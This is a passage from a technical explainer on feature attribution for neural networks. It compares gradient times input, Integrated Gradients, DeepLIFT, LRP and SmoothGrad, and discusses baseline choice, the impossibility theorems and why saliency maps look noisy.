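Setting x1 to zero raises the score from 1 to 2, so by removal x1 contributed 1 - 2 = -1, whereas gradient times input gives 4. Setting x2 to zero raises the score to 4, so by removal x2 contributed 1 - 4 = -3, which matches gradient times input. The two methods agree on x2 because h1 stays active from x2 = 1 to x2 = 0. They disagree on x1 because gradient times input assumes that the slope at (2, 1) holds down to x1 = 0. The slope changes as x1 falls below 1, where h1 switches off and h3, which has a weight of 3, switches on.

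Removal also has a drawback, because the two contributions it measures add up to -4, even though the score is 1 and an input of zeros would score 0.

In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) compared sensitivity and contribution. They trained a ReLU network to forecast the Lorenz system, a chaotic system of three equations, and calculated reference values for both quantities from the equations. They found that the methods measured different quantities rather than approximating one true explanation. The network explained 99.99% of the variance in the test data, yet its sensitivities and contributions could differ most from the reference values where its forecasts were best. Accurate predictions therefore don't guarantee that a network's gradient describes the process it predicts.

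### Gradient times input

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes gradient times input as a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if the input became zero. According to Ancona and colleagues, the method was originally meant to sharpen attribution maps. They add that it is unclear how much of the sharpness comes from the image itself, since multiplying by the image copies its edges into the map.

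The products add up to the score in the example because the network has no biases. Doubling the input doubles every weighted sum and leaves the forward mask unchanged, so the score doubles too. In a network with biases, the products usually don't add up to the score. For ReLU(x - 10) at x = 10.1, gradient times input assigns 10.1 to x, although the output is only 0.1. The bias accounts for the remaining -10.

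Multiplying by the input does nothing about saturation. For f at x = 2, gradient times input is 2 × 0 = 0.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed averaging the derivative over a range of inputs instead of taking it at one point. Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline x', an input that represents the absence of the features, and follows a straight line to the actual input x:

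IG_i = (x_i - x'_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x' + α(x - x'))/∂x_i dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the integral averages the derivative along the line. For f, with baseline 0 and input 2, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. Multiplying the average of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the full rise in the output.

The attributions always add up to the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline:

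IG_1 + IG_2 + ... = S(x) - S(x').

This property, called completeness, follows from the chain rule and the fundamental theorem of calculus. At each point on the line, the score changes at a rate equal to the sum of each derivative times x_i - x'_i, and adding up these rates along the line gives the total change. In practice, software averages the gradients at a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum of the attributions within 5% of the correct total, and advise users to check this for each explanation.

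In the example network, the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1) stays inside the region where x1 is greater than x2. The gradient is (2, -3) all along it, so Integrated Gradients gives (4, -3), the same as gradient times input. In *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) proved that the two methods agree for any ReLU network without biases when the baseline is zero, because such a network is linear along every ray from zero. They also removed the biases from standard networks, which let them compute Integrated Gradients with a single backward pass, and reported only a minor loss of accuracy.

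Completeness fixes the total but not how to divide it among the inputs. Suppose x1 first moves from 0 to 2, and x2 then moves from 0 to 1. The first step raises S_A from 0 to 4 and the second lowers it to 1, which gives (4, -3) again. If x2 moves first, it raises the score to 2, and x1 then lowers it to 1, which gives (-1, 2). Both pairs add to 1, but their signs are opposite. Shapley values, from game theory, average each input's contribution over all possible orders, which gives (1.5, -0.5) here.

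| Method applied to S_A at (2, 1) | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 4 | -3 | 1 |
| Setting one feature at a time to zero | -1 | -3 | -4 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 4 | -3 | 1 |
| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | 1.5 | -0.5 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (1, 2) | -0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight-line path as the only single path that always gives equal credit to features that play identical roles and have equal values. Shapley values also do this, by averaging over many paths. For min(x1, x2), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x1, while Shapley values divide it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between these answers is somewhat subjective.

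Later methods changed the integration path. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* introduces the broad structure of an image before its fine detail. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) follows causal paths and credits a feature with both its direct and indirect effects. Both methods satisfy completeness, so that property gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

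### DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation

Shrikumar and colleagues avoid the integral with a method called DeepLIFT. It runs the network on both a reference input, which serves as the baseline, and the actual input. At each ReLU, it replaces the derivative with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its weighted sum. A single backward pass then multiplies these ratios and the weights together, as the chain rule multiplies derivatives.

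For f, with a reference of 0, the weighted sum 1 - x goes from 1 to -1 and the ReLU's output goes from 1 to 0, so the ratio is 1/2. The path from x to f passes through two weights of -1, so the contribution of x is (-1) × 1/2 × (-1) × 2 = 1. DeepLIFT also removes the sudden jump for ReLU(x - 10). With a reference of 0, the contribution of x is 0 up to x = 10 and then grows steadily with the output.

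DeepLIFT was designed to be complete, and in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units it gives the same result as Integrated Gradients. In deeper networks the two can differ, because an average of products is not generally the product of the averages. Ancona and colleagues found them highly correlated in most of their tests. However, when a network multiplies the outputs of units together, as some networks for text do, DeepLIFT is no longer complete. Sundararajan and colleagues also object that DeepLIFT can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function, which cannot happen with gradients or Integrated Gradients.

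Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score and divides it among the units below in proportion to what each one added to the weighted sum. ε-LRP adds a small number ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by values close to zero. In the example network, the score of 1 divides into 2 for h1, -1 for h2 and 0 for h3. The weighted sum of h1 is x1 - x2 = 2 - 1, so its share of 2 divides into 4 for x1 and -2 for x2. The -1 from h2 all goes to x2. The result is (4, -3), the same as gradient times input.

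Ancona and colleagues explained this agreement by proving that ε-LRP equals gradient times input whenever ReLU is the network's only nonlinear function and ε is small enough to ignore. LRP in effect replaces the derivative of each unit with its output divided by its weighted sum. For a ReLU, that ratio is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not, like the derivative. The network may have biases, as long as they receive their own share of the score. The result does not extend to the sigmoid function, which equals 0.5 at zero, so the ratio grows without limit as the weighted sum approaches zero.

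DeepLIFT and LRP are modified backpropagation rules, which depart from the chain rule in the backward pass to produce an attribution. The proof shows that such a departure can make no difference for one type of unit and a large difference for another.

Ancona and colleagues also proved that, unless the model is linear, neither these methods nor removing single features can give attributions that correctly predict the effect of removing every possible set of features. One number per feature cannot represent interactions. On a handwritten zero, they ranked pixels both by the effect of removing each one alone and by Integrated Gradients, and then removed pixels in each order. The single-removal order changed the score faster at the start, but Integrated Gradients was better for larger groups, with the greater effect after about 20 pixels.

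### Choosing a baseline

Every complete method needs a baseline. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves this with a function that always outputs the same non-zero number. No feature affects the output, so every attribution should be zero, but then the attributions cannot add up to the output. The paper also proves that completeness conflicts with a local form of sensitivity. For example, the saturated function f is flat near x = 2, so a purely local method must give x an attribution of 0, but completeness with a baseline of 0 requires an attribution of 1.

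The choice of baseline can reverse the signs of the attributions. For the example network, Integrated Gradients gives (-0.5, 0.5) with baseline (1, 2), and both signs are the opposite of those with baseline (0, 0). The score of class A is 1 at both the input and the new baseline, so the attributions now add up to zero and explain why the two scores are equal rather than why the input has a score of 1.

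Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image. But the formula multiplies by x_i - x'_i, so with a black baseline, a black pixel gets an attribution of zero even if its blackness is the reason for the classification. Gradient times input has the same problem with features whose value is zero.

In some fields an input of zeros makes no sense. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie, 2026) points out that a heart never produces a recording of only zeros and that cardiologists compare recordings with one made at rest. It therefore uses a resting recording as the baseline, shifted in time to match the heartbeat in the recording being explained. Without the shift, the attributions would partly reflect where in the heartbeat each recording began.

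*FRInGe* (2026) reviews attempts to make the choice of baseline less arbitrary. One of them, Expected Gradients, averages the results over many baselines, usually drawn from the data. The attribution then depends less on any single baseline, but the user still has to choose which baselines to average over.

Benchmarks do not settle the matter. A common test, called deletion, replaces the highest-ranked pixels with a baseline value and checks how quickly the score falls. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that the choice of baseline changes which method wins, even for linear models. Zeros favour gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, among others, while random noise favours different methods. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions and ask researchers to report the baseline along with the map.

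### Shifting the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, tested whether explanations stay the same when the input is encoded differently. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then shifted the values to range from -1 to 0 and made a second network, changing only the first layer's biases to compensate for the shift. The two networks give identical outputs for every digit, so the researchers argued that the explanations should be identical too.

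The gradients were identical, but gradient times input gave different maps for the two networks. The same happens in the example network if we subtract 3 from x1 and adjust the biases to compensate. The input becomes (-1, 1) and the gradient stays at (2, -3), but gradient times input changes from (4, -3) to (-2, -3).

Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros also failed, since zero meant black in the first encoding and white in the second. It passed when the baseline was black in both. Kindermans and colleagues then shifted the pixels by a checkered pattern instead of a constant, and Integrated Gradients failed even with the black baseline. A shift based on a drawing of a cat made the cat's outline appear in the explanation of a digit. SmoothGrad, which averages a method's maps over noisy copies of an input, passed or failed depending on the method.

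These failures are less damaging to Integrated Gradients than they may seem. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) lists a property called affine scale invariance, which means that attributions stay the same when the input and the baseline shift or stretch together and the model compensates. In the checkered test, the input shifted by the pattern but the baseline did not, so the second explanation compared the digit with a different image. Users can avoid this by choosing a baseline for what it depicts and converting it whenever the encoding changes. Gradient times input does not allow this because its baseline is always zero.

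Shifting the input does not affect the gradient, but changing the input's units does. The reverse is true of gradient times input. Integrated Gradients is unaffected by either change if the baseline changes along with the input.

### The impossibility theorems

Many users want to know what would happen if a feature changed somewhat, for example whether a better credit score would help a loan application. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that complete and linear methods can be useless for this. The paper calls a method linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, are both complete and linear.

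The reason is already visible with a single feature. Consider three functions that equal 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2:

- x/2, which is rising at x = 2
- the saturated function f, which is flat there
- a function that climbs to 2 at x = 1 and then comes back down, so it is falling there.

With a baseline of 0, every complete method assigns x an attribution of 1 in all three cases. The attribution depends on the total change in the function's value from the baseline, so it cannot show how the function behaves near x = 2.

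Bilodeau and colleagues generalised this to any attribution value and any behaviour of the model near the input. Some model has both if the baseline lies partly or wholly outside that neighbourhood and the class of possible models is rich enough. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition. No rule for reading the attributions can therefore guarantee a better trade-off between true and false positives than random guessing, even if the neighbourhood is made smaller.

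This is a worst-case result, and trained networks might be better behaved than the models in the proof. To examine this, Bilodeau and colleagues first considered simple functions of the form axⁿ - x, with a drawn at random. Under mild conditions on the baseline, a complete and linear attribution disagreed in sign with the derivative at x = 1 for between a quarter and half of the functions.

They also trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. For each network, they asked whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was unusually responsive to that feature. They found the true answers by varying the feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Gradients did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but on images every method performed close to guessing.

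Integrated Gradients may still succeed at its own task of dividing up the difference between an input and a baseline, but the theorems show that users should not read its results as predictions about nearby changes. This kind of misreading occurs in published work. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

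The poor results on images are also a reason to be cautious about saliency maps. The gradients did not reliably predict how the networks responded when a single pixel changed by up to 10%, a small change by everyday standards.

### Questions that the gradient answers

The gradient reliably predicts the effect of small enough changes to the input. For example, it shows whether raising a feature slightly would raise or lower the score, and which feature would move the score most if each changed by the same small amount. In a ReLU network, these predictions are exact until a unit switches on or off.

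Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, in a small enough neighbourhood, one can always use the gradient to distinguish a feature that barely affects the output from one that affects it noticeably. Complete and linear methods cannot guarantee this. The gradient is also the right tool for finding adversarial perturbations, tiny changes to an input designed to alter the prediction. Ancona and colleagues give this as a practical use of sensitivity rather than contribution.

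For larger changes, the dependable approach is to make the changes and run the network again. Bilodeau and colleagues considered ten pixels that might contain a watermark and assumed a limit on how steeply the output can change. They calculated that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect, with probability above 90% and no false alarms, whether changing the pixels by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method is practical for testing a specific suspicion about a few pixels but not for mapping a whole image.

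## Why gradient maps look noisy

Raw saliency maps of image classifiers look speckled. Bright pixels cluster loosely around the object, but many others are scattered over the background for no visible reason. A few derivatives are so much larger than the rest that the map can look almost black unless they are capped. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) considered two explanations for the speckle. The scattered pixels may be central to the network's decision, or the raw gradient may be a poor proxy for importance.

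Backpropagation computes the derivative exactly, so the speckle is not measurement error. A map is "noisy" only in the sense that the gradient at one image poorly predicts something else the reader wants to know, such as the gradient at images that look identical, the effect of a visible change, or which pixels carry information about the class.

### Jumps between linear regions

A ReLU network's gradient jumps at the boundaries between linear regions. In the example network, it jumps from (2, -3) to (-3, 2) when the input crosses the line x1 = x2. A deep network has far more boundaries, so its gradient may jump many times between two images that look the same.

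Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied these jumps in untrained networks with random weights, a single numerical input and 200 ReLU units per hidden layer. They calculated the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between -2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative drifted gradually, like a random walk, but with 24 layers it looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

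They explained this by counting paths. The derivative is a sum over all paths from input to output, and a path contributes the product of its weights if every unit on it is active. Suppose each input activates half the units in a layer, and any two inputs both activate a quarter of the units. Then half the units active for one input are also active for the other, so over L layers the two inputs share 1/2^L of their active paths. Different paths have uncorrelated weights, so the two derivatives are correlated only through the shared paths, with correlation 1/2^L, or about 0.001 for ten layers. In residual networks, which have connections that skip layers, the correlation can fall much more slowly, roughly as 1/√L with suitable rescaling.

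The proof covers only untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected training to reduce the effect. The proof also compares derivatives at different inputs, not at neighbouring pixels of one map. It is therefore a better explanation of why maps of similar images might differ than of why a single map looks speckled.

Smilkov and colleagues moved in small steps from a photograph to a copy with added noise too faint for people to see. A trained network, Inception v3, classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives with respect to one pixel's red, green and blue values changed considerably, even relative to the largest derivative in the image. The team demonstrated this on one pixel and called their explanation of the speckle a conjecture.

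### Irrelevant features and pooling

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, proposed a different cause. A ReLU blocks a unit when its weighted sum is negative, whether or not the unit matters to the decision. A background feature with a positive sum therefore passes through, and its gradient also passes through during the backward pass.

To test whether saliency maps can highlight useless pixels, one study replaced a 10-by-10 corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with random values and trained a network on the result. The corner held no information about the class, and the network's test accuracy hardly changed, but its saliency maps were not blank there. The study concluded that the maps can be "untruthful". That is right if a map is supposed to show relevance to the task. But the map still measures sensitivity correctly, because changing the corner slightly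 changes the score slightly.

In another experiment, Kim and colleagues switched off activations for 100 images, either on the object or in the background. Switching off the object's activations reduced the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class much more than switching off the background's. Yet background features seemed to pass through the network about as readily as object features, although the researchers judged this by eye, without counting.

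Pooling also adds a pattern to the gradient. Max pooling sends a region's whole backward signal to one position, whereas average pooling spreads it evenly. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, found a checkerboard pattern in gradients that had just passed back through max pooling, and much less of it when average pooling was used instead. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar rise in fine detail. Some of the speckle therefore comes from the architecture and cannot represent anything the network learned.

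### Dependence on fine pixel patterns

Adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that make a network give the wrong answer, support the opposite view, that the speckle accurately shows what the network relies on. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attributed these errors to "non-robust features", patterns in the data that predict the class well but are fragile and incomprehensible to people. They built training sets in which only such patterns were useful, and networks trained on these sets still classified ordinary images well. A network that relies on such patterns should have a gradient that looks meaningless to a person.

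Later papers narrowed this claim. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that networks cannot learn good general representations from non-robust features alone, as they should be able to if these features were as useful as ordinary ones. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots of a particular set of weights. So a network's sensitivity to a fine pattern does not prove that the pattern helps it classify.

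In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025), Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues also argue that the speckle reflects the network. They trained networks that differed only in how sharply the activation function bends at zero. On Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a sharper bend gave gradients with more fine detail. This is good evidence that the speckle follows the shape of the function the network computes, but it doesn't show whether the function's sharp changes help accuracy.

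### Evidence that would separate noise from signal

Muzellec and colleagues directly tested whether a gradient still predicts how the score changes after its fine detail is removed, using the linear approximation S(x + ε) ≈ S(x) + ε · ∇S(x). Filtered gradients predicted the change almost as well as complete ones, and better than all-zero gradients, shuffled gradients or random noise. Most of the fine detail was therefore unnecessary for predicting the effects of the changes they tried.

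The result depends on the choice of ε. If ε consists only of fine detail, a filtered gradient predicts no change in the output, yet adversarial examples suggest that some fine changes affect the output greatly. A stronger test would compare the filtered and unfiltered gradients separately on coarse changes, random fine changes and adversarial ones. If the gradient's fine detail improved predictions only for adversarial changes, it would accurately describe the network's weaknesses but poorly describe how it handles ordinary images.

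Researchers can also use data where they know the location of the information, as Kim and colleagues did with the random corner, or retrain networks on only the pixels a map selects. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* still describes it as uncertain whether such noise encodes real features of the model or comes from the attribution method.

### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues responded to the jumps by averaging over them. Their method, SmoothGrad, has four steps:

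1. Make n copies of the image and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy.
2. Compute the gradient of the same class score for each copy.
3. Average the n gradients, keeping their signs.
4. Display the average, usually as absolute values.

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" reports that averaging the gradient maps of noisy copies of an image worked well when the noise was 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and that using more than about 50 copies made little visible difference.

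The average in the third step estimates the exact gradient of a different function. Let S̃ be the smoothed score, the average of S over all possible noise:

S̃(x) = E[S(x + ε)], where ε is Gaussian noise.

If feature i increases by a small amount t, and e_i is a list with 1 in place i and 0 elsewhere, the slope of S̃ is

(S̃(x + t e_i) - S̃(x)) / t = E[(S(x + t e_i + ε) - S(x + ε)) / t].

As t shrinks to zero, the fraction inside the average becomes the derivative of S at x + ε. It fails to do so only if x + ε lies exactly on a boundary between linear regions, which has probability zero. A ReLU network also has a steepest slope, so the fractions stay within fixed limits, and this is enough to allow taking the limit before the average. Therefore

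∇S̃(x) = E[∇S(x + ε)].

In the example network at (2, 1) with σ = 1, x1 stays above x2 with probability about 0.76, and x2 stays positive with probability about 0.84. The smoothed derivative is 2 × 0.76 - 3 × 0.24 = 0.80 for x1 and -0.80 - 0.84 = -1.64 for x2. Smoothing therefore shrinks both entries of the raw gradient, (2, -3), without changing their signs.

Smoothing works because differentiation amplifies fine ripples. The derivative of sin(mx) is m cos(mx), which grows with m, while Gaussian averaging multiplies the wave by exp(-σ²m²/2), which shrinks quickly with m. For the ripple with m = 10,000 that Srinivas and Fleuret described, averaging over noise with σ = 0.001 reduces the amplitude by a factor of e⁵⁰. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves in general that taking a gradient amplifies high frequencies and averaging over perturbations suppresses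 them.

Some versions of SmoothGrad, such as the one defined in *BayesGrad* (2018), average the absolute values of the gradient. The result is no longer the gradient of the smoothed score, because derivatives with opposite signs don't cancel. Suppose that three of four noisy copies of (2, 1) have the gradient (2, -3) and the fourth has (-3, 2). The signed average is (0.75, -1.75), but the average of the absolute values is (2.25, 2.75). Similarly, the smoothed version of |x| has a gradient of 0 at x = 0, while the average absolute derivative is 1. Averaging absolute values measures how strongly the score typically responds to changes near the input, in either direction.

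Smilkov and colleagues judged SmoothGrad mainly by eye and found its maps consistently more coherent than raw gradients in a random sample of 200 images. Kim and colleagues replaced the pixels that each method ranked highest in CIFAR-10 images, retrained the network and measured its accuracy. A good ranking should lower accuracy, but the area under the accuracy curve was nearly the same for SmoothGrad (0.554), raw gradients (0.557) and a random ranking (0.556).

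### RectGrad

Kim and colleagues' own remedy, Rectified Gradient or RectGrad, removes weak signals at every layer. Let a be a ReLU unit's output and R the backward signal arriving at it. Ordinary backpropagation passes R if a > 0. RectGrad passes it only if

a × R > τ,

where τ is a chosen percentile of these products in the layer. The product estimates the unit's contribution to the score, just as gradient times input does for a pixel. At the input, RectGrad multiplies the signal by the pixel values and discards negative results.

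Kim and colleagues illustrate RectGrad with the function a1 + 10a2 - 100a3 + 1000a4 at (3, 2, 1, 0). Multiplying each activation by its gradient gives 3, 20, -100 and 0. If only one unit can pass, RectGrad selects a2, which raises the output most. Selecting the largest activation would pass a1, and selecting the largest gradient would pass a4, which is inactive. Selecting the largest absolute contribution would pass a3, which lowers the output.

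In the example network, the products for class A are 2 for h1, -1 for h2 and 0 for h3. With τ = 0, only h1 passes, so the signal at the input is (2, -2). Multiplying by the input gives (4, -2), and discarding the negative entry leaves (4, 0), which removes the evidence against class A that x2 provides. With this threshold, RectGrad is the same as guided backpropagation times input, apart from the final removal of negative values. Guided backpropagation is well known for clean maps.

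For most of their RectGrad maps, Kim and colleagues used the 98th percentile as the threshold, so only about 2% of the units in each layer passed a signal. When they replaced the highest-ranked pixels and retrained the network, the area under the accuracy curve was 0.539, only slightly better than random. RectGrad was much better at finding pixels that the network could do without. When they replaced the lowest-ranked pixels, the area above the accuracy curve was 0.338, compared with 0.446 for raw gradients and 0.444 for a random ranking. RectGrad is therefore useful for finding dispensable pixels, but it modifies the backpropagation rule, so its output is not a gradient of the score.

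### Adversarial training

Changing how a network learns can also make its raw gradients clearer. For each training image, adversarial training searches for the small perturbation that increases the error most, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the perturbed image. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) reports that gradients of the error in networks trained this way follow edges and other visible features, while those of ordinary networks look like noise.

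Part of the reason follows from the linear approximation. If each pixel value may change by at most ε, the most harmful perturbation moves every value by ε in the direction of its derivative's sign. The error then rises by

ε × (|g1| + |g2| + ...),

where the g's are the derivatives of the error. Adversarial training thus penalises the sum of the absolute derivatives. Thousands of tiny derivatives scattered over the background become expensive. With 150,528 input values, derivatives of only 0.001 each and ε = 1/255, the error can rise by about 0.59.

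This explains why the speckle shrinks. According to Srinivas and colleagues, the remaining gradient resembles the object because robust training mainly suppresses the response to changes that lead away from natural images. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) had already reported that adversarial training moves gradients closer to the set of natural images, with some loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10.

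Methods other than adversarial training can also produce this effect. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found it under randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by combining its predictions over noisy copies of an image, much as SmoothGrad combines gradients. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the converse by training networks directly to have gradients that look meaningful to people, and found that the networks became more robust.

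### Whether large gradients mark useful pixels

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the assumption that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. They ranked the pixels of every image by gradient size, kept the top k%, set the rest to zero and trained a new network on the result. They did the same with the bottom k% and subtracted:

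DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k% - accuracy with the bottom k%.

A positive value supports the assumption. For ordinary residual networks on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the value was negative for every k below 40%, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful than those with the largest. Simpler fully connected networks gave a positive value on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, but did no better than chance for most values of k on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small images of clothing. Adversarially trained networks gave positive values on all four datasets.

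DiffROAR measures what a new network can learn from the selected pixels, which may differ from what the original network used. Shah and colleagues therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew which part of each image determined its class. Each image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One holds a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other holds the same meaningless pattern in every image. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and setting the pixels of the meaningless block to zero almost never changed a prediction. Yet the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

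Shah and colleagues suspected "feature leakage", in which the gradient for one image also highlights places where other images have useful features. When they always put the digit at the top, ordinary networks' gradients highlighted only the digit, as expected if leakage was the cause. They also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified setting with an infinitely wide network, where the gradient was equally large in every block that could hold the signal and zero elsewhere.

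Leakage clearly shows the difference between sensitivity and contribution. Drawing part of a digit in the meaningless block could well change the score, so a large gradient there may be accurate even though the block contributes almost nothing to the prediction. Leakage also means that stray brightness can have causes other than rapid fluctuations in the gradient, and averaging over small amounts of noise would not remove brightness that comes from those causes.

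### Smoothing the network as well

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, combined adversarial training with smoothing inside the network. After the first convolutional or residual block, they blurred each channel with a 3-by-3 Gaussian filter, mixed the blurred channels with learned weights and added the result to the original channels. They compared this design with ordinary and adversarial training on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

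They used 1,000 test images per dataset that all three versions classified correctly, and measured several properties of the maps:

- The Gini index measures sparsity. It is 0 if all pixels have equal values and approaches 1 if a single pixel holds everything.
- Relative output stability compares the change in the map with the change in the class scores when the input changes slightly but the prediction does not. Lower is better.
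- ROAD removes the highest-ranked pixels, fills the gaps with noisy estimates from their surroundings and measures how much the network's performance falls. Higher is better.

The table gives their results for raw gradients.

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Gini index | Relative output stability | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 89.9 | 9.5 | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
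| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial | 79.9 | 67.7 | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial with smoothing | 80.3 | 66.8 | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9 | 4.8 | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 80.5 | 54.3 | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial with smoothing | 80.8 | 53.9 | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
| ImageNette | Ordinary | 96.3 | 1.6 | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
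| ImageNette | Adversarial | 70.8 | 12.2 | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| ImageNette | Adversarial with smoothing | 66.6 | 13.5 | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser but less stable relative to the class scores. Adding smoothing recovered some of that stability, though almost none on CIFAR-10, and ordinary training still gave the most stable maps by this measure on every dataset. In a separate test that compared the maps before and after adding noise to the input, adversarial training did better than ordinary training, and smoothing improved it further. Bhusal and colleagues did not report results for smoothing without adversarial training, so their results don't show what smoothing would do alone.

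They also showed maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, who rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the map gave enough information to understand the decision. The average was 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing. The students' trust in the classification rose from 2.02 to 3.08 and 3.14 respectively, even though the ordinarily trained network was about ten percentage points more accurate on unaltered images in both of the study's datasets.

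### A better explanation or a different model

A clean map from an adversarially trained network is an exact gradient, but only of that network. Someone choosing a network to deploy can weigh clearer maps and greater robustness against lower accuracy. Retraining is of little help in auditing a network already in use, because it may remove the dependence on background or fine patterns that the audit is meant to find.

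SmoothGrad keeps the network's weights but explains a smoothed version of its score. Mehrpanah and colleagues call the difference between the original gradient and the gradient of such a substitute function the "explanation gap". They estimate it from the change in a map's expected frequency, a measure of its fine detail. For a ReLU network trained on ImageNette, SmoothGrad lowered this measure from 0.390 to 0.286, a gap of 0.104. For a network with a smoother activation function, the measure started at 0.202 and SmoothGrad hardly changed it. However, the estimate counts all lost detail as lost faithfulness, whether SmoothGrad removed a checkerboard pattern or a feature that the network uses.

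A user of SmoothGrad can check part of this by averaging the class scores over the same noisy copies. If the top class changes, the map explains a function that classifies the image differently from the network. If the top class stays the same, the map may be a reasonable summary of how the network treats images close to the original, but it still cannot reveal a weakness that exists only at the scale the noise averages out.

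## The deconvolutional network and what it was built to show

A gradient map shows how a class score would respond to changes in the image. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, instead asked which pattern in the image caused a particular unit inside the network to activate. The unit may be several layers below the class scores, and the answer need not refer to any class.

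Each kernel in a convolutional layer produces a feature map, a grid with one value for every position of the kernel. Displaying a first-layer kernel as a small image shows what its feature map detects, because the kernel multiplies pixels directly. Kernels in higher layers multiply the values of other feature maps, so displaying them reveals little. One existing alternative was to search for an image that maximises a unit's activation. Zeiler and Fergus objected that this search needs a carefully chosen starting point and does not show how much a pattern can vary before the unit stops responding. Another was to display the image patches that activate the unit most strongly, but these patches also contain details that play no part in activating it. Zeiler and Fergus wanted to show only the structure within each patch that stimulated the unit.

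### Origins in unsupervised learning

The name comes from an earlier model that learned features from unlabelled images. Zeiler, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *Deconvolutional Networks*, treated an image as the sum of several feature maps, each convolved with its own kernel. A convolutional network computes feature maps from an image, but in this model the feature maps generate the image, and an algorithm has to find maps that reproduce it. The first layer had nine maps, each slightly larger than the image, so many different solutions were possible. The algorithm looked for the one that minimised

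(λ/2) × (squared reconstruction error) + (sum of the absolute values in the maps),

where λ sets the balance between the two terms. The second term favours maps with few non-zero values. Working out the maps from the image and the kernels is a genuine deconvolution problem. After training on photographs of fruit and vegetables or of city scenes, the first layer contained edges, the second corners and curves, and the third more complex shapes such as boxes and groups of parallel lines.

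Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus (2011), in *Adaptive Deconvolutional Networks for Mid and High Level Feature Learning*, added max pooling. Reconstructing the image from a higher layer now required a way to reverse the pooling, so they introduced the pooling switches. If F stands for convolution with a layer's kernels and U for unpooling, the reconstruction from the third layer's feature maps z3 is

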